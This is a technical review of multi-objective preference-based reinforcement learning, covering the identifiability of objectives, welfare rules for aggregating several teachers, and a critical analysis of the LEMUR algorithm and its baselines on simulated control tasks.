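The table's model is hard to fit because its loss is not convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a learner that keeps going downhill reaches the bottom. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between scores. In the table's model, an "incomparable" label adds 0.03 to the loss if the advantages are (8, −8) or (−8, 8), but 2.39 at the midpoint, (0, 0). The loss therefore has two valleys with a ridge between them. In one valley the first clip is faster and the second smoother, in the other it is the reverse, and the label fits both equally well.

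A different formula would not avoid the non-convex loss. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, every model that meets three basic requirements has a non-convex loss for at least one answer. The most likely answer must be a clear preference when one clip is vastly better on every objective, "equal" when there is no difference, and "incomparable" when each clip is vastly better on some objective. Neural reward models already have losses that are non-convex in their parameters, so developers are used to training without a guarantee of finding the best fit, but here the problem remains even for the simplest linear reward.

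They also bound the gap between the learned and true distributions of answers. If the learner finds the best fit, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons. If it stops at a worse local minimum, the bound gains a term proportional to how often the teacher answers "incomparable", and more data does not reduce that term. For two objectives and a fixed number of features, they give a procedure that finds the best fit in a number of steps polynomial in $N$. Finding an efficient procedure for three objectives is an open problem.

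### What four answers identify

Perfectly predicting the teacher's answers determines the sum of her objectives, because her clear preferences depend on that sum, but it does not fully determine the individual objectives. With two objectives, the remaining ambiguity is mild. The learner cannot tell which is speed and which is smoothness, but a person can label them after watching a few clips.

The learner also cannot distinguish a teacher who is very sensitive to small conflicts from one who is less sensitive to large ones. Doubling $g$ and halving every gap between the objectives leaves all four probabilities unchanged. For example, the learner could recover Sprint's totals of (10, 1) as (7.75, 3.25), which have the same sum and half the gap. To be safe, Drago and colleagues set $g$ at or above its true value. An overestimate shrinks the learned gaps. Every policy that a weighted sum of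 the learned objectives selects is still on the true Pareto front, but the learner may miss the ends of the front. If the learned gaps are a quarter of their true size, putting all the weight on the learned speed objective is equivalent to putting 62.5% on true speed. Sprint is selected only when the true weight on speed is more than two thirds, so no weighting of the learned objectives selects it.

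With three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations of the objectives predict the same answers, so a learned "safety" objective may be a blend of safety, speed and comfort. Policies that weight the learned objectives almost equally are still Pareto optimal. When the weights are less equal, the guarantee is only approximate for three objectives, and there is no meaningful guarantee for more than three.

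The model also requires the number of objectives as an input. Finding the smallest number that explains a set of answers is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method.

Separate streams avoid these problems because the developer knows which objective each label is about. Drago and colleagues therefore class LEMUR, which has one teacher per objective, among methods that reduce the problem to single-objective ones. Separate streams require more human effort per pair. When the objectives are easy to name, as speed and smoothness are, that extra effort seems better than trying to disentangle the objectives later.

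### Vector rewards from ordinary choices

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, study a teacher who can only pick one option or the other. She has a hidden list of weights for $d$ objectives and tends to prefer the option with the higher weighted sum, with Bradley–Terry noise. They assume that differences between options are bounded and vary in all $d$ dimensions. Under these conditions they claim that a learner can approximate the Pareto front to within $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, from a number of comparisons proportional to

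$$\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

and that no algorithm can manage with fewer than a constant times $d/\epsilon^2$.

The proofs apply only when the objectives are known. The learner fits a logistic regression to the differences in vector return between options, so it must be given the speed and smoothness of every clip in advance, and it estimates only the teacher's weights. If the result also held for unknown objectives, it would weaken the case for separate streams, because ordinary choices would be enough.

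Her choices could not reveal the objectives in any case. Suppose she weighs speed and smoothness equally. Sprint, at (10, 1), has a weighted sum of 5.5, and so would a gait at (5.5, 5.5). She would treat the two alike in every comparison, so no amount of data on her choices would show which gait she was judging.

Feedback from one teacher with fixed weights does not reveal a front either. Cherukuri and Lala combine estimates from different subsets of the data into a range of weights, but if a single list of weights produced all the labels, every subset estimates that same list. A learner with access to the vector returns can trace the front by trying many weights, without any feedback from a teacher.

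The stated rate does not follow from the written steps either. To estimate the weights to within $\epsilon$, the proof needs the loss to be accurate to within about $\epsilon^2$, which by its own formula takes a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, that factor is 10,000 instead of 100. The claimed rate is probably right for estimating weights, since it matches the $d/n$ error for a single linear reward that Zhong and colleagues take as their starting point. The lower bound also applies more narrowly than stated. It assumes that the learner receives pairs drawn at random from a list in which only one pair is really informative. A learner free to choose its questions could ask about that pair every time, which would remove the factor of $d$.

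### Equal weights without a common unit

A developer who can name the objectives and sort the labels by objective can learn a reward model for each, with better guarantees than any method that separates the labels after they have been mixed, but the resulting rewards are in different units.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, one unit of Ben's reward is the gap between two clips at which he picks the better one 73% of the time. Suppose he starts watching each clip twice and answers more consistently. His fitted scores spread out, even though what he wants hasn't changed. If the scores double, the earlier table changes as follows.

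| Policy | Ana's total | Ben's total | Equal weights | Ben's total, doubled | Equal weights after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Canter | 8 | 5 | **6.5** | 10 | 9.0 |
| Jog | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Walk | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 18 | **10.0** |

The robot now walks instead of cantering, although Ben's ranking of the gaits has not changed and the developer has kept the policy weights at one half each. In the old units, those weights are equivalent to one third for Ana and two thirds for Ben.

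A developer can rescale the rewards, for instance by giving each the same spread over a reference set of clips. This removes the effect of how carefully Ben answers, but it also gives a teacher who hardly minds which gait the robot uses as much influence as one who minds a lot. Comparisons within each stream cannot show whether that is fair, because none of them measures Ana's gain against Ben's loss. Equal policy weights are a reasonable default only relative to a chosen normalisation, so the developer should state both the weights and the normalisation.

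### Compromises that weighted sums miss

Suppose the units are settled and the robot has three policies, which return (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) to Ana and Ben. If Ana's weight is $w$ and Ben's is $1-w$, the weighted sums are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. The third policy is the only one that gives both operators anything, but like Jog earlier, it loses under every weighting, because one of the first two sums is always at least 5.

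A Generalised Gini rule can select it. The rule sorts the totals from worst-off to best-off and gives the larger weights to the worse-off:

$$G(v) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i^{\uparrow}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$$

Here $v_1^{\uparrow}$ is the lowest total, whoever it belongs to. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the policy (4, 4) scores 4, while each of the others scores $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 10$, or about 3.3.

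Random choice complicates the argument. If the robot tosses a coin before each run to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10), each operator averages 5, which is more than 4. More generally, as Drago and colleagues note, weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front when the set of achievable averages is convex, as it is for randomised policies in a finite environment. But at equal weights, both extreme policies and every mixture of them score 5, so a training run that maximises the weighted sum may return a policy that gives Ben nothing.

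The coin is acceptable when the same people share many runs, no single run matters much, and a bad run does no lasting harm. If Ana and Ben use the robot every day, they do better by alternating than by accepting (4, 4) each time. The coin is much less acceptable when the task happens once, or when a different person bears the result of each run, as with a chatbot that gives half its users a useless answer. Under the Gini rule, this choice becomes whether to average over runs before or after applying the rule. Averaging first gives the coin a score of 5, which ranks it above (4, 4). Scoring each run and then averaging gives the coin 3.3, which ranks it below (4, 4).

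### Does a policy set avoid aggregation or postpone it?

The argument that separate reward models avoid aggregation is strongest when each person can have her own policy. A chatbot user who prefers short answers can select a policy that favours brevity, and nobody has to weigh her preferences against anyone else's. The reward models' scores don't need a common unit, because she judges the resulting behaviour rather than the scores.

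Two kinds of aggregation remain even then. The developer decides which policies the set contains, and a set built from weighted sums leaves out compromises such as (4, 4). One person's choice may also affect others. Bianconi's list of aims for a self-driving car includes the safety of other road users, and a passenger who picks the fast policy trades some of their safety for speed without their say.

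When one policy must serve everyone, training a set of policies only postpones the choice between them. Ana ranks Sprint, Canter, Jog and Walk in that order and Ben ranks them in reverse, so they still disagree after all four are trained. Either whoever controls the setting decides, or they hold a vote with more people and again have to choose between Borda, Copeland and other voting rules.

Postponing the choice of weights still has benefits beyond the freedom to switch later. People find it easier to judge a gait they have watched than a weight of 0.4. Vamplew and colleagues add that it is very difficult to write a function in advance that represents everyone's interests, and that the result may represent only the average person.

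The number of policies needed to keep the choice of trade-off open grows quickly with the number of objectives, $d$. By Cherukuri and Lala's count, covering all trade-offs to within $\epsilon$ takes a number of policies proportional to $(1/\epsilon)^{d-1}$, up to logarithmic factors. This part of their argument is standard geometry. Ignoring those factors, going from two objectives to five at $\epsilon = 0.1$ multiplies the number by 1,000. Vamplew and colleagues report that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and that most work considers two to four.

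The alternative is to commit to a welfare rule before training. Writing $V_m$ for the policy's value to person $m$, four common rules are:

| Rule | What it maximises | Choice among (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) | Can doubling one person's scores change the choice? | Can adding a constant to one person's scores change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m V_m$ | either extreme | yes | no |
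| Max-min | $\min_m V_m$ | (4, 4) | yes | yes |
| Nash | $\left(\prod_m V_m\right)^{1/M}$ | (4, 4) | no | yes |
| Gini, 2/3 and 1/3 | $\sum_i w_i V_i^{\uparrow}$ | (4, 4) | yes | yes |

The mean counts every gain equally, whoever receives it. Max-min, the rule in MaxMin-RLHF, depends only on the worst-off person's total. Gini ranges between the two. It equals the mean when the weights are all the same, and max-min when all the weight is on the lowest total.

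Nash multiplies the values, so it depends on percentage gains and not on each person's unit. That makes it attractive for rewards learned from comparisons. But it needs a zero point, which comparisons do not supply either. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to everyone's reward to keep all values positive, and they warn that different constants can lead to different policies. In the example above, (4, 4) has the highest product, 16. Adding 10 to every score turns (10, 0) into (20, 10), with a product of 200, and (4, 4) into (14, 14), with a product of 196, so the compromise loses. A developer might set zero at a fallback, such as the robot standing still, but people have to agree on the fallback.

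Committing early has several advantages. The people affected can argue about the principle before they know which policy it selects. Outsiders can check whether the developer followed it. Training can aim directly at the compromise the rule ranks highest, which a set of weighted-sum policies may not contain. The rule can also account for uncertainty in the learned rewards. Zhong and colleagues score each candidate policy by its welfare under the least favourable rewards that still fit the data, and they bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the best deterministic one. The bound is the reward error given earlier, multiplied by a factor that grows when the comparisons cover the best policy's behaviour poorly.

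Announcing the rule also gives teachers a reason to exaggerate. Under the mean, for example, Ben gains influence by giving answers that widen the spread of his fitted scores. Zhong and colleagues assume that nobody does this, and they acknowledge later work showing that methods like theirs may not reward honest answers. Park and colleagues propose having labellers report how strongly they favour each answer and charging them in a way designed to make honesty their best strategy. Keeping the choice of policy open does not remove the incentive to exaggerate, because people can also vote strategically.

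The two approaches work well together for a shared robot. Ana and Ben could first agree on a rule and a fallback. The developer could then train policies across a range of trade-offs, including one that optimises the rule directly, and Ana and Ben could apply the rule to what the robot actually does.

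## Simulated control: how rewards and trade-off policies are learned together

LEMUR fits a separate reward model to each teacher and trains a set of policies that weigh those rewards differently. Adikari and colleagues assembled it largely from existing parts. The exploration phase and the rescoring of old experience come from *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method for learning from one teacher. The policy learner, originally designed for known rewards, comes from *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023). The reward model follows *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025).

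Most tests of LEMUR's components use MO-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run. At every step the simulator computes two reward components: forward velocity and a control cost, which is a negative number that moves further below zero as effort increases. The learner has no access to either component. Two scripted teachers, which are short programs that stand in for people, use the components to compare clips. One gives velocity a weight of 0.6 and control cost 0.4, and the other reverses the two. These teachers are milder versions of Ana and Ben, since each now gives weight to both criteria, and they keep those names below.

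### The training loop

With the settings for MO-Cheetah, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Run the robot for 100,000 steps without a teacher, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states. Save the experience in a pre-training buffer, and copy it into a replay buffer, the store from which the policies will learn.
2. For each teacher, draw 300 random pairs of 50-step clips from the pre-training buffer and ask which clip is better.
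3. Fit one reward model to Ana's labels and another to Ben's.
4. Rescore everything in the replay buffer with both models.
5. Let six policies control the robot, each with its own policy weights. Add their experience to the replay buffer, update all six on random samples from it, and adjust the policy weights from time to time.
6. Return to step 2 at regular intervals until the policies have taken 750,000 steps.

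Each teacher answers 3,900 questions by default, which makes 13 rounds.

The first step exists because an untrained robot mostly twitches. Two clips of twitching look alike, and a teacher can say little about them. During exploration the robot therefore earns

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s$ is the robot's current state and $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state already in the buffer. A state that resembles many earlier ones has close neighbours and earns little. Maximising this reward approximately maximises the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how evenly the robot's experience spreads over them.

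Each reward model is a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, which takes the robot's state and action as input. The two networks share no parameters, and each is trained only on its own teacher's labels, so a run of bad answers from Ben cannot alter Ana's reward. However, neither network can use the other's data to improve its estimates, which the shared-structure methods of Zhong and colleagues allow.

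LEMUR learns its policies with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that pairs a critic with an actor. The critic predicts how much reward will follow an action, and the actor shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. Felten and colleagues changed the critic so that it predicts a separate total reward for each objective. The policy weights then combine those totals into a single number.

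Soft actor-critic is also off-policy, which means a policy can learn from experience that a different policy produced. The six policies can therefore share one replay buffer. When the policy that favours Ana produces a sprint, the policy that favours Ben can also learn from that data how much effort sprinting takes.

### Teacher profiles, query weights and policy weights

LEMUR has three sets of weights, which are easy to confuse because each is a list of numbers that add up to one.

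| | What the weights combine | Who or what sets them | Example on MO-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher profile | The simulator's components, into one teacher's overall preference | The experimenter, once | Ana: (0.6, 0.4) |
| Query weights | The same components, for a single question | A random draw around the profile | (0.55, 0.45) |
| Policy weights | The teachers' learned rewards, for a single policy | An even spread at first, then a fixed adjustment rule | 0.8 for Ana, 0.2 for Ben |

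The lists can also differ in length. The simulator for MO-Hopper, a hopping robot, has three components (velocity, jump height and energy use) but still two teachers, so a profile has three entries and a set of policy weights has two.

LEMUR adjusts each policy's weights using a rule meant only to keep the policies apart. It never learns the weights from feedback, so no teacher says how much Ana's preference should count against Ben's. The rule compares each policy with its nearest neighbour on the Pareto front of the policies found so far. If the policy does at least as well as that neighbour on an objective, the rule multiplies the policy's weight on that objective by 1.05. Otherwise, it divides the weight by 1.05. If a policy starts with equal weights, then leads on Ana's objective and trails on Ben's in ten comparisons in a row, it ends up with about 73% of its weight on Ana's objective.

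The profiles limit how different the policies can be. A policy that puts weight $w$ on Ana and $1-w$ on Ben gives velocity a total weight of

$$0.6w + 0.4(1-w) = 0.4 + 0.2w,$$

provided that the reward models are accurate and use the same scale. Even a policy that serves Ana alone gives velocity only 60%, and one that serves Ben alone still gives it 40%. Six evenly spaced policies therefore cover just the middle fifth of the possible trade-offs between velocity and effort.

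The proviso about scale also matters. A scripted teacher always picks the clip with the higher weighted total, however small the difference, so once the model orders the clips correctly, multiplying all the learned scores by a larger number always improves the Bradley–Terry fit. The size of each learned reward then depends on how long and how fast its network trains, and the published settings include no step that puts the two rewards on a common scale. Felten and colleagues found that scale has visible effects even with true rewards. They normalised the rewards in their version of the cheetah task, but most of the best policies still clustered at the fast end because velocity had the larger range. LEMUR's two teachers mix the same components in similar proportions, which probably keeps the scales of their rewards closer than those of velocity and effort would be.

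### Labels under a known weighting

In LEMUR's main version, each teacher's model returns not a single score but a vector $\hat{R}$ with one entry for each of the simulator's components, and each question comes with query weights $\omega$. The predicted chance that the teacher prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2 \mid \omega) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\omega\cdot(\hat{R}_1-\hat{R}_2)}},$$

where $\hat{R}_1$ and $\hat{R}_2$ are the vectors for the two clips, added up over their 50 steps. The network doesn't receive $\omega$ as an input. The weights enter only through this formula.

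Suppose the model scores clip 1 above clip 2 by 3 on velocity and below it by 3 on control cost. Under weights of (0.6, 0.4), the gap is $1.8 - 1.2 = 0.6$, so the teacher should choose clip 1 about 65% of the time. An advantage of 1 on velocity and 0 on control cost would also give a gap of 0.6, so if every question used the same weights, the labels could not distinguish the two explanations. Under (0.7, 0.3), the gaps differ, at 1.2 and 0.7. Varying the weights therefore lets the learner infer the velocity and control-cost scores from labels that only show which clip the teacher chose.

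Adikari and colleagues draw the query weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random weights that add up to one. The draws average to the teacher's profile, and a concentration parameter, here 30, controls how tightly they cluster around it. For Ana, about two thirds of the draws put the weight on velocity between 0.51 and 0.69. In about 13% of her questions, that weight falls below 0.5, and the scripted Ana answers as if she cared more about effort than speed.

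Once the model has learned from these answers, LEMUR combines its outputs, using the profile as weights. Ana's reward is 0.6 times the first output plus 0.4 times the second, and the policies receive only that number. The components need to be accurate only for profiles close to hers.

All this requires the learner to know Ana's profile and the exact weights behind every label. A real Ana would have to decide which clip she prefers when speed counts for 55% and effort for 45%, then answer again for 63% and 37%, and keep her answers consistent. Mu and colleagues explicitly assume a teacher who can compare any two clips under any weighting without the answers ever forming a cycle, which few people could do.

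They prove that easier questions, which compare policies on one objective at a time, are enough in principle to find every policy on the Pareto front, including those that weighted sums miss. The construction requires comparing every policy with every other, so it isn't a practical algorithm. But people can answer "which clip is faster?", as the annotators in the toast experiment by Torne and colleagues did.

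Adikari and colleagues argue that the assumption is weaker than one already made in any test with scripted teachers, where the experimenter knows each teacher's utility function. This defence is not persuasive, because the experimenter's knowledge is normally hidden from the learner, and here the learner receives part of it. They also say that the query weights help LEMUR learn from fewer labels but are not required.

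The main version of LEMUR is a poor test of whether separate streams are necessary, because its scripted labels all follow from the same two components and the recorded weights. In the example above, Ana prefers clip 1 under (0.6, 0.4) and Ben prefers clip 2 under (0.4, 0.6), and a single model with the score differences (3, −3) predicts both choices. When the weights are recorded with each label, the two teachers no longer contradict each other, so one vector model could in principle fit both streams.

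A variant without profiles gives better evidence about what separate streams can do. For each teacher, Adikari and colleagues replaced the vector model with three ordinary networks that each return one score. This version used no profiles to fit the rewards or rescore experience. Over five runs on MO-Cheetah, its policies still improved steadily for both teachers. The version with known weights reached higher returns and varied less from run to run, possibly because the extra constraints from varied questions discourage overfitting, though the researchers don't claim to have established this. A developer collecting preferences from real people could use the simpler version and accept somewhat worse policies for the same number of labels.

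### One transition, two rewards, two policies

The replay buffer stores the robot's experience as transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. In LEMUR the reward is a list with one number per teacher. The algorithm recomputes this list for every transition in the buffer after each round of questions.

In one example transition, the robot pushes off hard with its back leg. The invented figures below show this transition over one round of new labels. Each of the two models estimates both velocity and control cost, and their estimates can differ because the models learn separately.

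| | Before the new labels | After the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's model: outputs | (1.5, −1.0) | (2.0, −1.0) |
| Ana's reward, using (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Ben's model: outputs | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −2.0) |
| Ben's reward, using (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Value to a policy with weights of 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Value to a policy with weights of 0.2 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben | 0.34 | −0.32 |

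Ben's first model underestimated how much he dislikes effort. The new labels correct this, and the stored reward changes from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.8, −0.6). The state, action and next state stay the same. The robot's single recorded push now encourages the first policy to push off hard and discourages the second from doing so.

Without the rescoring, the second policy would keep learning from the old value, which is too high by 0.66. The critic would also pass almost all of this error back to the previous step, and from there to earlier steps, because it learns to predict the reward for a step plus 0.99 times the predicted value of what follows.

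### Learning rewards and policies in the same run

Alternating between questions and policy training could help because teachers can then judge behaviour that did not exist at the start, which corrected the Pong player of Christiano and colleagues. It could also help because scores from fresh reward models can replace out-of-date ones, as in the example above.

The second reason matters most for off-policy learners, because they reuse old experience. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by using on-policy algorithms, which learn only from recent behaviour. Lee and colleagues kept the old experience and rescored all of it after each update to the reward model. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, using 1,400 labels. Rescoring greatly improved performance, and adding the exploration phase improved it further.

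Only the second reason applies to LEMUR. All its questions use clips from the pre-training buffer, even in the last round. Once the cheetah has learned to gallop, both reward models score the gallop, but neither teacher ever judges one. If a reward model wrongly gives a high score to a strange gait that appeared late in training, the teachers can't correct it because later questions never include that gait.

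Because the algorithm picks its clips at random from a fixed collection, the developer could ask all 3,900 questions before training any policy and expect to learn just as much from the answers. The policies would then train with the final reward models from the start, and nothing would go out of date. Adikari and colleagues do not report a comparison of the two approaches, so their results show that repeated rounds can work but give no evidence that the repetition helps.

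LEMUR learns to run well from clips of undirected exploration. This is probably partly because velocity and control cost are simple functions of the robot's state and action, so a network can extrapolate from slow to fast movement. Learning this way would be harder if a teacher cared whether the gait looked natural. Drawing some of the later questions from the replay buffer would be a small change to the algorithm and would let teachers see what their feedback had produced.

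### Component tests

Adikari and colleagues removed parts of LEMUR in turn on MO-Cheetah and measured each teacher's true return from the policies, averaged over five runs.

In LEMUR's own test, removing the shared replay buffer reduced performance the most. If the six policies divide the 750,000 steps equally, each has only 125,000 of its own to learn from when it cannot use the others' experience. The benefit of sharing has little to do with preferences, so any developer training several policies could use a shared buffer. Felten and colleagues saw signs of this benefit with true rewards on their cheetah task. The version with both a shared buffer and adjustable policy weights generally had the largest hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a policy set equals or beats, but two other measures showed no clear winner.

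Removing the rescoring caused only a modest drop, smaller than the results of Lee and colleagues might suggest. This may be because LEMUR's later questions concern the same collection of clips as its first ones, so the reward models change less between rounds and the old scores stay roughly right. The tasks and the number of labels also differ, and nobody has tested these explanations separately.

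Without pre-training, the policies improved faster at first but finished with lower returns. Adikari and colleagues conclude that varied early experience leads to better reward models. That is plausible, but in LEMUR the pre-training buffer supplies both the policies' first experience and every question. Removing it changes both, so the test cannot show which matters more.

The researchers compared their usual rule for adjusting the policy weights with fixed weights and with weights redrawn at random for every update. All three reached similar returns for both teachers. The researchers still kept the usual rule, citing stability and better coverage in other environments.

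The version with random weights is the most informative of the three. Its policies don't receive the weights as an input, so each one learns from an average over many draws, which weights Ana and Ben equally. All six policies therefore aim at roughly the same compromise. Ana and Ben did about as well with six attempts at one compromise as with six different trade-offs, which makes sense given the narrow range of trade-offs with these profiles. On this task, most of LEMUR's success for the two teachers does not seem to depend on leaving the balance between them undecided. Policies that cover a wide range of trade-offs could still matter a great deal for teachers who disagree more sharply.

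The last test replaced soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm. With PPO, both LEMUR and the oracle, the version that trains on the teachers' true rewards, learned far more slowly over the same number of simulator steps. Errors in the learned rewards therefore cannot be the main cause of the slowdown. PPO learns less from each step because it discards old experience.

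Lee and colleagues looked more directly at how much human effort this takes. With 1,400 labels on each of three walking and running tasks, their off-policy method matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. With the same number of labels, a PPO version of the method by Christiano and colleagues fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. The methods also differed in how they explored and chose questions, and adding the exploration phase to the PPO version improved it on two of the three tasks. Reusing experience therefore explains only part of the gap.

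## Simulated control: comparison with fixed aggregation

Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR with five other methods on four simulated tasks to test whether it beats methods that merge the teachers' preferences. They ran each method with five random seeds. LEMUR usually served the two teachers best, and the researchers conclude that combining conflicting rewards into a single score degrades performance. The comparison doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because the methods that merged preferences also differed from LEMUR in other ways.

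### Four tasks and two teachers

Besides MO-Cheetah and MO-Hopper, the tasks include MO-LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land on a pad, and MO-MetaWorld, in which a robot arm closes a drawer. Each task has two scripted teachers, again called Ana and Ben.

| Task | Reward components | Ana's profile | Ben's profile | Average profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-LunarLander | main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel, progress to the pad, landing outcome | (0.3, 0.05, 0.6, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.3, 0.6, 0.05) | (0.175, 0.175, 0.6, 0.05) |
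| MO-Hopper | velocity, jump height, energy use | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.55, 0.3, 0.15) |
| MO-Cheetah | velocity, control cost | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| MO-MetaWorld | task progress, control effort | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The teachers disagree less than their descriptions suggest. On MO-LunarLander, Ana and Ben both give a weight of 0.05 to the landing outcome and a total of 0.35 to fuel, and they differ only over which engine's fuel matters more. Yet Ana is described as wanting a stable landing and Ben as wanting to save fuel.

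On MO-Cheetah, Ben supposedly prefers a slow, economical gait. One policy for which Adikari and colleagues published both returns earned 2,332 for Ana and 1,485 for Ben. Solving the two return equations gives a velocity total of about 4,025 and a control cost of about −208. Ben's return is therefore 1,610 from velocity minus 125 for effort. His return would rise if the robot ran 10% faster, unless the effort more than doubled, so he, like Ana, mainly wants the robot to run fast.

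### The rival methods

Two of the five baselines are simple. The mean-reward baseline fits one reward model to each teacher, as LEMUR does, but trains a single policy on the average of the two rewards. The pooled baseline fits one reward model to all the teachers' labels and trains a single policy on that model's reward. The other three baselines come from earlier papers.

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) starts from demonstrations. For each expert, it trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a policy's, while training the policy to produce behaviour that the network classifies as the expert's. The network's scores then provide a reward for that expert's behaviour. Next, one person compares pairs of runs, and her answers determine the weight given to each expert's reward. The method chooses pairs for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining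 weightings. MORAL learns the trade-off from feedback instead of fixing it in advance, but it returns only one policy.

In one test, a simulated agent had to fight a fire and rescue six lost people within 75 steps. With MORAL, the agent rescued 5.8 people on average and spent 40 steps on the fire after 25 comparisons. With a single reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons using Christiano and colleagues' method, it rescued 5.6 but spent only 12 steps on the fire. MORAL also had 50 demonstrations and the true reward for firefighting, so the test doesn't show that MORAL needs 40 times less information.

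A second test illustrates a benefit of separate rewards. Two experts demonstrated different chores, but both avoided breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues then deliberately answered 25 questions in favour of breaking vases, and the policy still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both learned rewards discouraged breakage, so no weighting of them could encourage it, though this protection covers only standards that every expert follows.

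Mu and colleagues designed Pb-MORL for a single teacher. It learns one vector reward model and trains policies for a range of weights. They tested it on five tasks, including energy storage and highway driving, and compared it only with an oracle that used the true rewards. Pb-MORL scored lower than the oracle on one measure in a resource-gathering game but higher on both measures in highway driving, so the oracle's score is a useful reference but not an upper limit. They suggest that the oracle did worse in highway driving because it first learned to drive too aggressively and had to relearn after collisions.

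Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023), in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, propose FPbRL, which learns a vector reward from comparisons based on overall welfare. It then trains one policy to maximise a Generalised Gini rule, which gives extra weight to the worse-off objective. They report efficient and fair policies in three environments. A later version, *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026), extends the claim to imperfect preferences.

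Adikari and colleagues tried to make their comparison fair. Every method had the same exploration data and the same number of simulator steps, and those that learn rewards from comparisons received the same number of labels from each teacher. The researchers replaced MORAL's original learner, PPO, with soft actor-critic, which clearly improved its results on MO-Cheetah. Pb-MORL's original learner can't handle continuous actions, so on every task except MO-LunarLander they gave it the same six-policy learner as LEMUR. They kept PPO for FPbRL on the three tasks with continuous actions because Siddique and colleagues had derived that method for an on-policy learner.

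### How the test scores a set of policies

For each teacher, the main results report the best recent return from any policy in the set. LEMUR's set has six policies, while the mean-reward baseline has one.

In the earlier table of invented gaits, Sprint gives Ana 10 and Ben 1, Canter gives them 8 and 5, and Walk gives them 2 and 9. Under this protocol, the three gaits together score 10 for Ana and 9 for Ben, although no single gait gives both. A method that found only Canter would score 8 and 5. Scoring a set this way is appropriate if Ana and Ben can each have their own robot, but it overstates what the set can do for them if they share one. Adikari and colleagues acknowledge that the two best returns may come from different policies, yet they describe LEMUR as balancing both objectives simultaneously.

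Taking the best of six policies also favours LEMUR even when its policies differ only by chance. If six returns are drawn independently from the same bell curve, the highest is typically about 1.3 standard deviations above the average. The researchers reply that their comparison with Pb-MORL is matched because both methods have six policies. This is a good answer for the three tasks where both methods use the same learner, but it doesn't address the comparison with single-policy methods.

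Two further measures describe the whole set. *Hypervolume* is the size of the region of outcomes that at least one policy equals or beats, measured from a poor reference point $z$:

$$\text{HV} = \text{volume}\Big(\bigcup_{p} [z, p]\Big).$$

Here $p$ is the list of returns from one policy, and $[z,p]$ is the box with $z$ and $p$ at opposite corners. With two objectives, the volume is an area. If $z = (0,0)$, Canter covers a rectangle of area 40. Adding Sprint and Walk raises the total to only 50, because the rectangles overlap. One good compromise can therefore account for most of the hypervolume.

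*Sparsity* measures the gaps between neighbouring policies. It is the sum, over all objectives, of the squared differences between neighbouring returns in sorted order, divided by the number of gaps per objective. For Sprint, Canter and Walk, it is $(2^2+6^2+4^2+4^2)/2 = 36$. Lower values mean more even coverage, but a set of nearly identical policies also scores low. Sparsity is undefined for a single policy.

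Mu and colleagues prefer a third measure, expected utility, which averages the weighted return over randomly chosen weights. They argue that hypervolume depends too heavily on policies at the edges of the front.

### The results

The mean-reward and pooled baselines made almost no progress on any task. MORAL improved early on MO-LunarLander and MO-Hopper, but its returns on MO-Hopper later fell. Adikari and colleagues suggest that MORAL's reward models, which stay fixed after the demonstrations, became unreliable as the policy reached new situations. Peschl and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness, a drop in performance when they trained a new policy on rewards learned from demonstrations.

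FPbRL earned reasonable returns on MO-MetaWorld, though it didn't learn to close the drawer, and it made no progress elsewhere. Pb-MORL learned on every task but generally gave both teachers lower returns than LEMUR. The measures for whole sets show a much smaller difference between LEMUR and Pb-MORL:

| Task | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, Pb-MORL | Sparsity, LEMUR | Sparsity, Pb-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
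| MO-LunarLander | 11,000 ± 348 | 10,900 ± 574 | 3.1 ± 2.7 | 4.1 ± 1.4 |
| MO-Hopper | **3.67 ± 0.28 million** | 2.27 ± 0.03 million | **250 ± 6** | 1,068 ± 355 |
| MO-Cheetah | 48.6 ± 1.3 million | 49.0 ± 1.2 million | 3,002 ± 1,581 | 4,129 ± 2,826 |
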